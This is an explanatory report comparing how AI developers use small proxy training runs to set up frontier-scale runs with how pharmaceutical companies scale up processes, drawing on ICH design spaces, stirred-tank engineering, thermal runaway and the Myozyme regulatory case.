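# Transferring process knowledge from small proxy models to frontier-scale training runs, compared with pharmaceutical scale-up

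## Background: design spaces, proxy models and the problem of scale

Scaling up means moving a production process from a small version to full size, and it is hard wherever the full-size process costs too much to experiment on. A drug company that wants to know how stirring speed affects its product tries several speeds in a laboratory vessel, then has to work out what the results mean for a production tank. Similarly, a company that trains large AI models tries out settings, data and designs on small models, then commits to one combination for a large model it will train once. Each company hopes that its process knowledge, meaning what it knows about how inputs and settings affect the finished product, will still hold at full size.

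*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, estimates that a first small batch of a drug that meets the standards for use in people costs $3 million to $10 million, and a medium or large batch $25 million to $50 million. Experimenting at full scale is even harder in AI. According to *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026), training a frontier language model, one of the most capable of its day, takes tens of thousands of specialised processors, and developers get one attempt at that scale.

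The small experiments are expensive in total. In March 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that final training runs made up a small share of spending on computing for research and development at the three companies it studied. Final runs probably make up a somewhat larger share of the calculations than of the spending, because experiments leave processors idle more often.

### Design spaces in drug manufacture

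The drug industry's vocabulary for this problem comes largely from the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies in Europe, Japan and the United States agree on common guidelines. ICH's *Pharmaceutical Development* (Q8(R2), 2009) starts from the principle that a company has to design quality into a product because testing cannot add it.

A process parameter is a setting the maker can vary, such as stirring speed or drying temperature. A critical quality attribute is a physical, chemical, biological or microbiological property that must stay within limits for the product to be fit for use. PharmTech (2009) lists common critical quality attributes for a tablet that releases its drug at once, including dissolution, impurities, the amount of active ingredient and its uniformity from tablet to tablet.

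The design space connects the settings to the attributes. ICH defines it as the "multidimensional combination and interaction" of input variables, such as the properties of raw materials, and process parameters that the maker has "demonstrated to provide assurance of quality". Regulators don't treat new settings as a change to the process if they stay inside an approved design space, but a company that moves outside it normally has to go back to the regulator because that does count as a change.

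ICH illustrates the idea with a tablet. Two parameters of granulation, the step that binds powder into grains before pressing, affect how fast the tablet dissolves, and the company wants dissolution above 80%. With parameter 1 at 46, parameter 2 can range from 0 to 1.5, and with parameter 2 at 0.8, parameter 1 can range from 43 to 54. The acceptable range of each depends on the value of the other, so the boundary of the design space is a curve. If a curve is awkward to use in the factory, the company may register a smaller rectangle inside it, with parameter 1 between 44 and 53 and parameter 2 between 0 and 1.1. If the tablet must also resist crumbling, that requirement has its own acceptable region, and the design space is the overlap of the two regions.

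A company can also vary one parameter while holding the others constant. This gives a proven acceptable range, but ICH states that a collection of such ranges is not a design space, because it doesn't establish which values work together. For the tablet, the two ranges above show that parameter 2 can go up to 1.5 and parameter 1 can go up to 54, but not whether 1.5 and 54 work together. Similarly, an AI developer who tunes a learning rate at a single batch size doesn't know whether that rate will work at another.

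ICH lets a company develop a design space at any scale, provided that the company justifies its relevance to production.

### What happens in a training run

A large language model is a neural network, a long calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The calculation contains a great many adjustable numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. Training produces their values, so they are part of the product and, despite the name, do not correspond to process parameters, which the maker chooses.

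The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). These counts may leave out the largest models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Outsiders studying scale-up therefore depend on what developers choose to publish and on academic experiments with much smaller models.

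Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes through the network's layers in order. Depth is the number of layers. Width is roughly how many numbers each layer passes to the next.

Training starts from random weights, as *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes, and an optimization procedure then fits them to the training data. For a language model this means updating the parameters step by step so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, in the account given by IBM's *What is LLM training?* The measure of how badly it predicts is the loss. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average, over T positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that it gave to the token that really came next:

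L = −(1/T) Σ ln *p*

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. If the probability were one in ten, the loss would be about 2.30. Developers usually report validation loss, which they compute on text they kept out of the training data.

To reduce the loss, the training program calculates its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. Writing θ for the weights and η for the learning rate, one step is:

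θ (new) = θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate sets the length of each step. Training wastes computation if the rate is too low, and the loss can fluctuate or diverge if it is too high. Batch size is the amount of text used in each step. The optimizer is the rule that turns a gradient into a step. The formula above is the simplest such rule. The widely used Adam optimizer also adjusts the step for each weight based on that weight's recent gradients.

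Choices of this kind are called hyperparameters, or simply settings. Pistoia Alliance's *DS3* explains that their best values cannot be learned from the training data, and that each combination needs a full cycle of training and testing. Trying every combination of five values for each of four settings would take 625 cycles, which is not feasible with a frontier model.

Pretraining is the first and usually longest phase of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Later phases use smaller and more carefully chosen material to train the model to follow instructions, reason at length or decline certain requests. Most of what developers know about predicting large models from small ones concerns pretraining, especially its validation loss.

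### What developers learn from proxy models

The training recipe is the full set of choices that determines a run, including the architecture, data, optimizer, settings and random seeds. A developer trains a proxy model under a scaled-down version of the recipe to learn about the full-size run, called the target run. The proxy often uses a thousandth of the target run's computation or less. It usually has fewer parameters, but sometimes it has the same number and trains on fewer tokens.

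Some settings in the recipe have to change with model size. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) separates such a setting into a constant ν, which the developer tunes once for the problem at hand, and an exponent γ, which determines how the setting changes with width. In the simplest form, the learning rate at width *n* is ν·*n*^γ. If γ is −1, a model sixteen times as wide trains at a sixteenth of the learning rate. The developer therefore carries over both ν and the scaling rule from the small run, and both have to be right.

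Developers use proxies to choose training data as well as settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that data teams at frontier companies routinely train a small model on each candidate dataset and recommend the dataset that does best. A different team then tunes the large model's settings to suit that dataset, so the ranking of datasets has to hold despite both an increase in size and a change of settings. Developers also compare architectures at small size, and they forecast the target run's loss by fitting a formula, called a scaling law, to the losses of several proxies and extending it upwards. König and colleagues cite one such forecast, in which Bi and colleagues accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxies with a thousandth of its compute.

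König and colleagues treat decisions about the recipe as questions of cause and effect. Take a recipe ψ, a change *a* (a lower learning rate, say) and an outcome *y* (the loss). The effect of the change is the expected outcome with it minus the expected outcome without it:

τ(*a*, *y*; ψ) = E[*y*(*a*) | ψ] − E[*y*(∅) | ψ]

Proxy experiments can measure this difference very well for a scaled-down recipe ψ′, since a developer can afford many small runs and can change one thing at a time. But the decision concerns ψ. The effect might be the same at both sizes, change with size in a regular way that a scaling law can capture, or do neither. König and colleagues argue that proxy experiments alone cannot establish which, so someone has to run larger experiments. They also point to several reports that scaling laws for model and dataset size hold only while the composition of the pretraining data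 stays the same, so a change of recipe, like a change of size, can make a prediction wrong.

### The comparison with drug scale-up

The two vocabularies line up fairly well:

| Drug manufacture | AI training |
|---|---|
| Input material (drug substance, fillers) | Training data |
| Process parameter (drying temperature) | Training setting (learning rate) |
| Critical quality attribute (dissolution) | Model property that must stay within limits (loss, or the absence of a harmful behaviour) |
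| Pilot batch | Proxy run |
| Production batch | Target run |

The comparison with pharmaceutical scale-up is an analogy, and evidence is needed to show how far it holds. One clear difference is that a drug maker repeats the production batch for years, while a model developer does the target run once.

No one appears to have proposed a design space for training large language models. The nearest equivalent comes from pharmaceutical science. *Machine Learning-Enabled NIR Spectroscopy. Part 3* (Ali, Muthudoss and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called "Hyperparameter by Design". The researchers wanted a neural network to estimate how much active ingredient a tablet contained from its near-infrared spectrum. They treated the network's settings as a drug developer would treat process parameters, varying them together in planned experiments. They first tested 36 combinations over a wide range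 of layer sizes and training lengths, then 22 over a narrower range. From the results they identified what they call a design space and chose a network with layers of 35, 4 and 11 units. When they moved the settings between low, middle and high values, the network explained between 91% and 93% of the variation in the test data.

That is recognisably the ICH procedure applied to training, but we can learn little from it about scale. The laboratory, pilot and production scales in the study are those of the tablets, and the network stayed the same size throughout. It had only about 14,000 parameters, and the researchers' settings make it equivalent to a linear formula.

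Other work applies ICH's ideas to AI, but not to the training recipe. Manzano, Fernàndez and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Qualification*, used data from a motor in normal operation to train an algorithm that detects abnormal readings, then tested it under 29 planned motor conditions that combined speed, braking, imbalance and misalignment. Dini and Burazer, in the industry blog article *AI Algorithm Qualification*, match ICH's terms, including design space, to AI tools that run inside drug factories. Neither work addresses whether settings from a small model suit a large one.

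### Settings, forecasts and assurances

Drug makers and AI developers have relied on small runs to choose settings for larger runs, to forecast the larger runs' results, and to provide assurance that nothing harmful will appear at scale. Each use needs different evidence to justify it.

A setting is a value, or a rule for computing one, that the maker uses at full size. It can be slightly wrong without ruining the result. For example, a learning rate somewhat below the best one wastes some computation but may do no other harm. This also makes a setting hard to check, because a target run can go well even if the setting wasn't the best. To find out whether it was, the developer would have to repeat the run with other values, which the proxies were meant to avoid.

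Forecasts are easier to check, because the developer writes down a number before the target run and can then compare it with the result. But the forecast covers only what the developer chose to predict. Loss is an average over a vast quantity of text, so a model can reach its predicted loss while a particular ability turns out much better or worse than expected. König and colleagues note that scaling laws for scores on standard tests, called benchmarks, have sometimes worked and sometimes given mixed results.

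An assurance, by contrast, is a claim that something unwanted will be absent from the full-size process or its product, such as an impurity, a breakdown halfway through training or a dangerous ability. A clean result at small scale is equally consistent with the unwanted thing never occurring and with it occurring only above some untried size. König and colleagues make this point most clearly for emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that by definition a proxy below the threshold cannot show them. More small runs do not help to tell the two possibilities apart, however carefully the developer controls them. ICH's definition of a design space includes assurance, so a developer with only a well-tuned learning rate and an accurate forecast of loss does not yet have a design space.

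## Scaling up a stirred tank, and what drug regulators ask of small-scale evidence

A stirred tank is a cylinder with a rotating impeller and, usually, a jacket for heating or cooling. Drug makers use such tanks to blend, dissolve, crystallise and react ingredients. Engineers can calculate how conditions inside a tank change with its size, and the calculation shows why a design space established in a laboratory vessel may not apply in production.

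### From 1 litre to 1,000 litres

Suppose a company develops a process in a 1-litre vessel and wants to run it in a 1,000-litre tank of the same shape. Volume grows with the cube of length, so every length grows tenfold, including the impeller's diameter. The company has to choose a stirring speed for the larger tank.

Cleaver reports in *Rules of Thumb*, a guide for chemical engineers, that engineers scaling up a stirred tank most often keep the power per unit volume constant, which keeps small-scale turbulence about the same. In turbulent flow, the impeller's power input to the liquid is proportional to N³D⁵, where N is the stirring speed and D is the impeller's diameter. The volume is proportional to D³, so power per volume is proportional to N³D². If D grows tenfold and power per volume stays constant, N must fall to 10^(-2/3), or about 22%, of its original value.

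This choice determines how several other quantities change. The impeller's tip speed is proportional to ND, so it increases 2.2-fold. The Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in the liquid, indicates how turbulent the flow is. It is proportional to ND², so it increases 22-fold. Mixing time in turbulent flow is inversely proportional to N, so it increases 4.6-fold. The University of Manchester's *Stirred-Tank Reactors* gives a similar figure of just over 4.5. The wall area grows 100-fold while the volume grows 1,000-fold, so each litre has a tenth as much wall area.

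The longer mixing time alone can spoil a process. Cleaver's rule for a typical tank is that the impeller has to turn 39 times to mix the contents. This takes about 4 seconds in the 1-litre vessel, at 600 revolutions per minute, and 18 seconds in the 1,000-litre tank, at 129 revolutions per minute. Cleaver also advises that mixing is not a problem if the reaction's half-life is at least eight times the mixing time, or 31 seconds in the small vessel and 145 seconds in the large one. Mixing therefore should not limit a reaction with a one-minute half-life in the laboratory, but it may do so in production, where the same recipe could convert less of the starting material.

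The company could hold something else constant instead. Each row of this table shows what happens when lengths grow tenfold, with every figure a multiple of its value in the small vessel:

| Held constant | Stirring speed | Tip speed | Reynolds number | Mixing time | Power per volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power per volume | 0.22 | 2.2 | 22 | 4.6 | 1 |
| Tip speed | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
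| Mixing time | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Reynolds number | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 0.0001 |

No row keeps every quantity at 1. Keeping the mixing time constant takes 100 times the power per litre, or 100,000 times the power in total, which is rarely practical. Keeping the tip speed constant protects fragile material, but mixing then takes ten times as long. The company therefore has to know which quantity governs its product's quality, and good results at 1 litre aren't enough to establish that.

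Small experiments can help if they reproduce conditions in the large tank, which Cleaver suggests doing even if the small vessel could do better. In this example, the company could slow the laboratory stirrer to 129 revolutions per minute and see whether the product tolerates slow mixing. The imitation is imperfect because, with a liquid like water, the Reynolds number in the small vessel would drop from about 13,000 to about 2,800, below the 10,000 or so at which flow becomes fully turbulent. In the production tank it would be about 280,000.

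### Thermal runaway

The company can choose the stirring speed, but a larger tank of the same shape always has less wall area per litre. This matters most when the reaction gives off heat, because the whole volume produces heat while the jacket removes it only through the wall. At 1,000 litres, each square metre of wall must carry ten times as much heat as at 1 litre.

A warmer mixture loses heat faster, which tends to steady the temperature, but it also reacts faster and so produces more heat. The Soviet chemist Nikolai Semenov worked out when the second effect wins. Semenov (1942), in *Thermal Theory of Combustion and Explosion*, compares two rates, which in simplified form are:

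heat produced = V·q·e^(−E/RT)

heat removed = h·S·(T − T₀)

Here V is the volume, T the absolute temperature of the mixture, T₀ the temperature of the wall and S the wall's area. The activation energy E measures how strongly warming speeds up the reaction, R is the gas constant, q depends on the mixture, and h measures how easily heat crosses the wall. Plotted against temperature, heat removal is a straight line and heat production is a curve that gets steeper. In a small enough vessel the two cross, and the mixture warms to the temperature where they cross and stays there. As the vessel grows, the curve rises relative to the line until they only touch. In any larger vessel they never meet, so there is no steady temperature and the mixture heats up faster and faster, which engineers call thermal runaway.

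At the size where the curve and the line touch, the mixture is only about RT₀²/E warmer than the wall. Semenov found that for the reactions of interest this difference was rarely more than a few tens of degrees, so a process can be close to runaway without being very hot.

It is convenient to measure the warming in units of RT₀²/E and call it *u*. The condition for a steady temperature is then, to a good approximation:

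ψ = *u*·e^(−*u*)

The Semenov number ψ is the heat the reaction would produce at the wall temperature, divided by the heat the wall would remove if the mixture were RT₀²/E warmer than the wall. The right-hand side is largest at *u* = 1, where it equals 1/e, or about 0.37, so no value of *u* satisfies the equation if ψ is larger than that.

With a wall at 77°C (350 K) and an activation energy of 80 kilojoules per mole, RT₀²/E is 12.7 degrees. If ψ is 0.05 in the 1-litre vessel, the mixture settles 0.7 degrees above the wall, which an operator could easily overlook. If only size changes, ψ is proportional to the width of the vessel, and the mixture in a 100-litre pilot tank settles 4.1 degrees above the wall. The mixture stops having a steady temperature at just under 400 litres, so it has none at 1,000 litres, where ψ is 0.5. An engineer who drew a straight line through the first two results,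 against width, would instead expect about 9 degrees of warming at 1,000 litres.

In this example, the outcome changes abruptly even though the recipe stays the same and the tank grows smoothly. The straight-line extrapolation failed because it left out the mechanism. The engineer could have predicted the threshold, since measurements of ψ and E in the 1-litre vessel are enough to calculate it from Semenov's theory.

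Real batches can tolerate a somewhat higher ψ, because the reaction uses up its ingredients and eventually stops. *Thermal Explosions with Extensive Reactant Consumption* (1983) shows that the sharp threshold then becomes a range over which the peak temperature rises steeply, and that the critical ψ can be two or three times the classical value. A company can also add cooling coils or use a colder jacket, but it has to plan for these before running the large tank.

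A long series of small batches can reveal little about heat, as a fatal explosion in Florida showed. On 19 December 2007, a reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories, which made a fuel additive, killing four people and injuring 32. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) report *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), one of the owners had run about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor, which sometimes needed heating and never needed cooling. The production reactor held 2,450 gallons, about 9,300 litres. Three of its first ten batches, including the first, gave off unexpected heat, and T2 responded by adjusting the recipe and procedures. It later raised the batch size by a third, with no record of any new analysis. CSB's own tests found a second, more violent reaction, between the sodium and the solvent, above 390°F (199°C). The owner's laboratory tests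 had never gone above 380°F. Size was only part of the cause, since the explosion happened on the 175th production batch and CSB concluded that the cooling had failed. But T2 had no backup for the cooling, and nothing in the one-litre tests had suggested that cooling was essential.

The CSB had already investigated four other runaway reactions in which companies failed to recognise the hazard. Its May 2026 report on a November 2024 accident in Louisville, *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson*, again lists the understanding of reaction hazards among the safety issues.

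### What ICH asks of a small-scale design space

If a drug company relies on a design space developed in a small vessel, ICH asks it to justify the small-scale work and discuss the risks of scaling up. The guideline sets no minimum size for the experiments and no limit on how much larger the production scale can be.

If the company wants one design space to cover several scales, ICH also asks it to describe that space in scale-independent parameters, meaning quantities whose acceptable range stays the same when the size changes. AI developers hope to get the same stability from muP, a set of rules meant to keep the best learning rate constant as a model gets wider. In ICH's example, the design space for mixing a product sensitive to shear (the tearing effect of liquid layers moving at different speeds) could specify shear rate instead of stirring speed. The company can also use scaling factors,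 dimensionless numbers such as the Reynolds number, or a mathematical model of scale-up.

The table above shows what this prevents. Suppose a shear-sensitive product survives stirring at up to 600 revolutions per minute in the 1-litre vessel. If the company registered that stirring speed as its limit, it could run the 1,000-litre tank at ten times the tip speed it had tested. A limit on tip speed, which Cleaver recommends holding constant for such materials, would allow only 60 revolutions per minute in the large tank. But the tip-speed limit is scale-independent only for shear damage. At 60 revolutions per minute, the large tank mixes ten times more slowly than the small vessel, so an attribute that depends on mixing could still fail.

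ICH's rule against combining separate acceptable ranges matters especially in scale-up, because increasing a tank's size changes several conditions at once. A product might pass separate tests of slow mixing and poor cooling but fail when the two occur together, as they do in a larger tank.

ICH says that finding the edge of failure, the boundary beyond which the product no longer meets its quality attributes, can be helpful, but does not require it. A company that skips this step avoids many deliberately failed batches, but does not know how large its safety margin is. Two processes can both pass every test at 1 litre even if one is far from the edge and the other is very near it. A change of scale that shifts the edge slightly would then harm only the second.

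### The dispute over testing at full scale

By 2012 regulators in several countries doubted whether boundaries found at small scale would hold in production, and some had asked companies to check them with production-size batches. In *Verification of Design Spaces Developed at Subscale*, Garcia, McCurdy and colleagues (2012) replied for the industry that companies cannot always make large batches for this purpose and proposed a range of science-based alternatives. Mapping a boundary with batches this large is expensive because it takes many of them, and some are expected to fail. But the industry had an interest in avoiding that expense, and the expense does not make a small-scale boundary more reliable.

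*Q8, Q9, & Q10 Questions and Answers*, which an ICH working group prepared and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued in July 2012, states that a company does not have to re-establish the entire design space at commercial scale. The company should, however, make an initial check that the design space is suitable before commercial manufacturing starts, covering the critical quality attributes that scale-dependent parameters influence. Companies can use theory, simulations and known scale-up factors to predict which parameters are scale-independent, and experiments to test the prediction. The guidance is stricter about mathematical models. If a model supports a design space at commercial scale, the company should verify the model at that scale.

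### What verification has to show

In October 2013, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and FDA, which had been assessing some applications together since March 2011, published a common position on verification at full scale. Their *Questions and Answers on Design Space Verification* defines the purpose of verification as showing that, within the design space, scale-up effects are under control and do not harm the product's expected quality.

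The agencies explicitly don't require the company to repeat its laboratory experiments at commercial scale, verify entire areas of the design space or find the edge of failure. Companies often do the initial verification only in or near the normal operating range, the region around the target settings that covers everyday variation. This is practical because the factory will run there, so its early production batches provide the evidence at little extra cost.

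The rest of the design space then has regulatory approval but no full-scale evidence. EMA and FDA warn that a later move into this unverified area may bring "higher or unknown risks", because scale-up effects might be different there or the company's model might include a wrong assumption. They therefore expect verification to continue throughout the product's life. If a company has run a dryer at 50°C for three years and wants to run it at 60°C, still inside the approved space, it assesses the risk and may take extra measurements during the change.

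A verification protocol is the company's written plan for doing this. EMA and FDA suggest that it contain:

- a list of the scale-dependent parameters whose effect on critical quality attributes the company has not verified at commercial scale
- the risks that scaling up could pose to those attributes
- a discussion of whether the company's existing controls can deal with the risks
- any additional controls it needs

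An AI developer could draw up a similar list before a training run, but in either industry the list can include only effects that someone has thought of. T2's owners were probably unaware of the second reaction in their recipe, so a protocol would have included it only if writing one had led them to test at higher temperatures.

The agencies require no further steps to reduce the risk from a company that has shown its design space to be scale-independent, and in Europe the company does not have to submit a protocol. Companies therefore have a good reason to find out which quantity governs quality, since knowing it can replace a great deal of full-scale testing. But much then depends on the demonstration. In the shear example, the company would have to show both that tip speed accounts for the damage and that slower mixing does no harm.

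EMA wants the plan in the application, where its assessors review it and can object to weaknesses before approval. FDA expects the company to keep the plan at the manufacturing site as part of its quality system, although a summary in the application can help reviewers. An FDA inspector might therefore not read the full plan until later.

If a batch from a new region of the design space fails to meet its quality attributes, the agencies say the problem may lie in the design space itself or in the company's risk assessment or verification plan. The company must report any resulting change to the boundaries under each region's rules. An approved design space can therefore be revised, and the agencies clearly expect some small-scale boundaries to be wrong.

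Companies sometimes confuse verification with process validation, but the two are separate. Validation shows that the whole manufacturing process gives consistent results at its normal settings. Verification covers only the steps that have a design space, and checks whether scale effects remain under control when the settings change. A company may need both if a change is risky. EMA's example is a product that still meets its limits but is now close to an edge of failure that the company had found in the laboratory. A company that never looked for the edge cannot tell when it is getting close, so finding the edge is more useful than ICH's wording suggests.

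### A cancer drug under review

A Pfizer tablet for advanced kidney cancer shows how these rules work in practice. In *Case Study 2* (2014), Tone Agasøster of the Norwegian Medicines Agency and Graham Cook of Pfizer describe the review from both sides. In one step of making the drug substance, Pfizer added an anti-solvent, a liquid that makes the dissolved drug come out as crystals. The company varied the order of addition, the temperature and quantity of the anti-solvent, and the quantity of another reagent. The quantity of anti-solvent had the largest effect, followed by its temperature. Pfizer used a statistical model of the results to map the combinations that gave crude drug more than 96% pure, and a later wash raised the purity above 99%.

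During the review, European regulators told Pfizer to verify its laboratory or pilot results with suitable experiments at full production scale. Pfizer responded with a protocol for verifying the normal operating ranges, using batches it was making anyway for clinical trials, stability studies and process validation. If it later moved a parameter into an area of higher or unknown risk, it would verify that area at commercial scale. The regulators accepted that Pfizer need not send them the resulting data, though inspectors could ask for it. They did not let the protocol cover changes of scale or equipment, so Pfizer would have to file separately for those.

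The regulators first asked for full-scale experiments, then settled for a plan to run them if they became necessary. Agasøster and Cook compared the 2012 protocol with the 2013 answers and found it largely consistent with them. However, the protocol gave only limited information about the scale-up risks and about whether Pfizer's controls could handle them, and the agencies might now ask for more.

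Pfizer did have a control that did not depend on the design space being right. The process used palladium as a catalyst, and the regulators asked how many batches, and of what size, supported Pfizer's claim that later steps removed it. The company had added impurities at worst-case levels in small-scale experiments and measured how well the process cleared them. It also tested the product for palladium after crystallisation, and this test works equally well at any batch size. Agasøster and Cook left open for further discussion whether such controls make up for a design space based only on small-scale studies. They can for palladium, because the company knows to look for it.

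### The current rules

Industry has since published more evidence for its position. *Case Studies in the Applicability of Drug Substance Design Spaces* (Thomson, Seibert and colleagues, 2015) collects case histories from several companies that confirmed the relevance of laboratory design spaces to commercial production. The cases show that such confirmation is possible, but the companies chose them to illustrate successful strategies, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a laboratory boundary fails at full size.

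ICH members approved the latest version of their shared answers in October 2024. EMA's *ICH Q8, Q9 and Q10 Questions and answers (R5)* (2025) confirms that a design space can apply to scale-up "when appropriately justified". A company does not have to run its full-scale qualification batches at the outer limits of the space, but it must have explored the space sufficiently during development. It also doesn't have to study the interactions among all parameters if it can justify its choice of which to study with a risk assessment.

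A company can therefore sell a drug for years without having made a batch near the boundaries of its approved design space. For those regions, regulators rely on the company's account of how the process works, its promise to check the process before operating there, and tests of each batch. If a batch fails, the company can discard it and make another.

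## Myozyme: the same drug from a larger tank judged a different product

A company can discard a bad batch only if its tests can detect it. Detecting one is harder when living cells make the drug, because the molecules in each batch vary and no set of tests can describe them completely. The US company Genzyme made one such drug, Myozyme, in 160-litre tanks. In April 2008, the FDA decided that Genzyme's version from 2,000-litre tanks was a different product.

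Myozyme contains alglucosidase alfa, a manufactured version of an enzyme that people with Pompe disease lack or have too little of. The enzyme breaks down glycogen, the body's stored sugar, inside lysosomes, the compartments where cells digest waste. Without enough of it, glycogen builds up and muscles weaken. The *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2007) from Japan's drug regulator, PMDA, is the fullest public account of the drug's scale-up. It estimates that about one person in 40,000 has the disease. When the disease begins in infancy, it affects the heart, and almost all untreated babies die within a year of birth. When it begins later, the muscles gradually fail, including those used for breathing.

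### How the tank can change the enzyme

Genzyme produced the enzyme in hamster cells that carried the human gene. The gene fixes the order of the enzyme's 896 amino acids, but not the sugar chains that the cell attaches at seven places on the molecule. The cell builds these chains, which make up roughly a tenth of the molecule's weight, in several steps. It doesn't complete every step on every molecule, so a batch is a mixture. One of Genzyme's tests separated the mixture into about 11 forms.

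The sugar chains affect where the enzyme goes in the body. Some carry mannose-6-phosphate, which binds to receptors on muscle cells and gets the enzyme into their lysosomes. Others end in sialic acid, and enzyme molecules with less of it tend to leave the blood sooner and end up in the liver. Even a small change in these chains could matter because so little of the drug reaches muscle. In mice bred to lack the enzyme, the liver took up between 15% and 58% of a dose from the 160-litre process, and the heart took up at most 0.6%.

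Nutrients, acidity, dissolved gases and waste products such as ammonia can all alter the sugar chains, and several of these depend on the size of the tank. A 2,000-litre tank is 2.3 times as wide as a 160-litre tank of the same shape. At the same stirring power per litre, mixing takes about 1.75 times as long, so cells may spend more time in pockets with too little oxygen or too much of a newly added ingredient. The cells could still grow well and produce plenty of enzyme, but with slightly different sugars. No public document identifies which condition, if any, changed the sugars on Myozyme.

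### Approval at two scales

Genzyme first made the enzyme in tanks of 30 and 60 litres, then moved to 160 and later to 2,000. According to Bionity's *Genzyme Receives FDA Approval for Lumizyme for Pompe Disease*, in 2006 European regulators approved enzyme made at the 2,000-litre scale for all patients, while the FDA approved enzyme made at the 160-litre scale. The European decision involved a judgement about scale, because the main clinical trials had used enzyme from 160-litre tanks.

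The small tanks could not supply every American patient, so Genzyme reserved their output for infants and children. From May 2007 it gave the product made at the 2,000-litre scale free to severely affected US adults, under a temporary programme arranged with the FDA. Meanwhile it applied to sell that product in the United States as Myozyme.

To approve such a change, a regulator has to find the old and new products comparable. This means that they are highly similar and that the company has good grounds for believing the remaining differences will not make the drug less safe or less effective. The molecules need not be identical, which a maker of complex proteins can rarely show. The company usually begins with laboratory tests of structure and activity, and may need studies in animals or patients if these leave doubt. Comparability concerns the finished product, unlike verification at full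 scale, which concerns the design space of a process.

The FDA concluded that the sugar chains differed too much. Because the sugars are involved in the enzyme's uptake into muscle, the agency considered the 2,000-litre material a new drug that needed its own clinical trial data, according to *Genzyme's Myozyme knocked back after scale-up* in Chemistry World.

### What the Japanese review disclosed

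Japan's regulator, the PMDA, had reviewed the 2,000-litre product more than a year earlier. Genzyme had compared the enzyme from the two scales in laboratory tests of properties including structure, breakdown products, reaction rate, binding to the mannose-6-phosphate receptor and uptake by patients' cells. The PMDA reported no significant differences in these tests.

Differences did appear in mice. Genzyme gave them single doses from batches made at each scale and measured exposure, which combines how much enzyme is in the blood with how long it stays there. The table compares each 2,000-litre batch with a 160-litre batch tested in the same experiment. All five differences were statistically significant.

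| Experiment | 160-litre batch | 2,000-litre batch | Difference in exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A015 | A017 | −17% |
| First | A015 | A018 | +17% |
| Second | A015 | A022 | −37% |
| Second | A015 | A025 | −28% |
| Third | A012 | A020 | −27% |

Four of the five larger-scale batches left the blood sooner. In the first experiment, however, batches A017 and A018 differed from each other more than either did from the small-scale batch. Genzyme had chosen them to compare the beginning and end of the culture period, so when it collected the enzyme may have mattered as much as the size of the tank.

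Genzyme thought that sialic acid explained the differences, but it can't be the whole explanation. Across several batches, exposure rose with sialic acid content, and the 2,000-litre batches tended to have slightly less of it, though still within the range of the 160-litre batches. But the two batches in the third experiment had sialic acid contents within 2% of each other, and the larger-scale batch still gave 27% less exposure. More of it went to the liver and less to the heart, which took up between 0.24% and 0.37% of the dose, compared with 0.33% to 0.60% for the small-scale batch. Because the experiment compared only one batch from each scale, it can't show that scale caused these differences.

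In its defence, Genzyme pointed out that batches from both scales had reduced glycogen in mice equally well. The high dose weakens that evidence. The mice received 100 milligrams per kilogram every week, ten times the rate for patients, and in other studies doses of that size had cleared all detectable glycogen from the heart. An enzyme that reached muscle somewhat less efficiently could have done just as well at such a dose.

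Genzyme had found no apparent difference in how patients' bodies handled the two products, but only five of the patients compared had received the 2,000-litre product, and PMDA noted that this might be too few. PMDA still recommended approval in January 2007. It accepted Genzyme's limits for sialic acid and mannose-6-phosphate for the time being because no one had reported a significant difference in effectiveness or safety between batches within those limits, but it advised the company to reconsider both using results from recent batches.

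Much of the evidence remains secret. The published Japanese review blanks out the limits for both sugars, the names of several tests, and an ingredient that Genzyme had started adding when it grew the cells to fill the larger tank. The review describes this addition as the most important change in that scale-up. Genzyme had also moved a filtration step later in purification. Outsiders therefore cannot separate the effect of the larger tank from that of these changes.

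The US record is no more complete. FDA's *Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2008) announced that three hours of discussion on how Myozyme's manufacture and biochemical properties affected its clinical performance would be closed to protect trade secrets. The Los Angeles Times (2010) wrote that the larger-batch enzyme "apparently" had more sugar molecules on its surface. An outsider can't judge whether the FDA was right from that description or from a slight drop in sialic acid, because both are too vague.

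### The disagreement over the 2008 decision

Genzyme objected that both products were effective and safe. At the time of the decision, 41 countries had approved the 2,000-litre product and about 900 patients were taking it, including 138 adults in the United States. Genzyme's chief executive, Henri Termeer, called the FDA "clearly more conservative" than the European and Japanese authorities.

Experience with 900 patients would probably have revealed a product that was dangerous or did not work at all. A modest loss of effect, which might still matter for a baby with a failing heart, was much harder to detect because Pompe disease progresses at very different speeds in different people and no one had assigned similar patients to the two products and compared them.

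The regulators disagreed even though they shared technical guidelines on comparability. Lincoln Tsang, who chaired a regulatory committee of the UK's BioIndustry Association, told Chemistry World that the United States, Europe and Japan had shared these guidelines since about 2005, but that outcomes could still differ, even within one agency, because assessors have to judge the data. When Genzyme moved to 4,000-litre tanks, European regulators again relied on physical and chemical measurements, and approved the new product because it was comparable to the one from the intermediate scale. The FDA would not assume that differences in the sugars were harmless.

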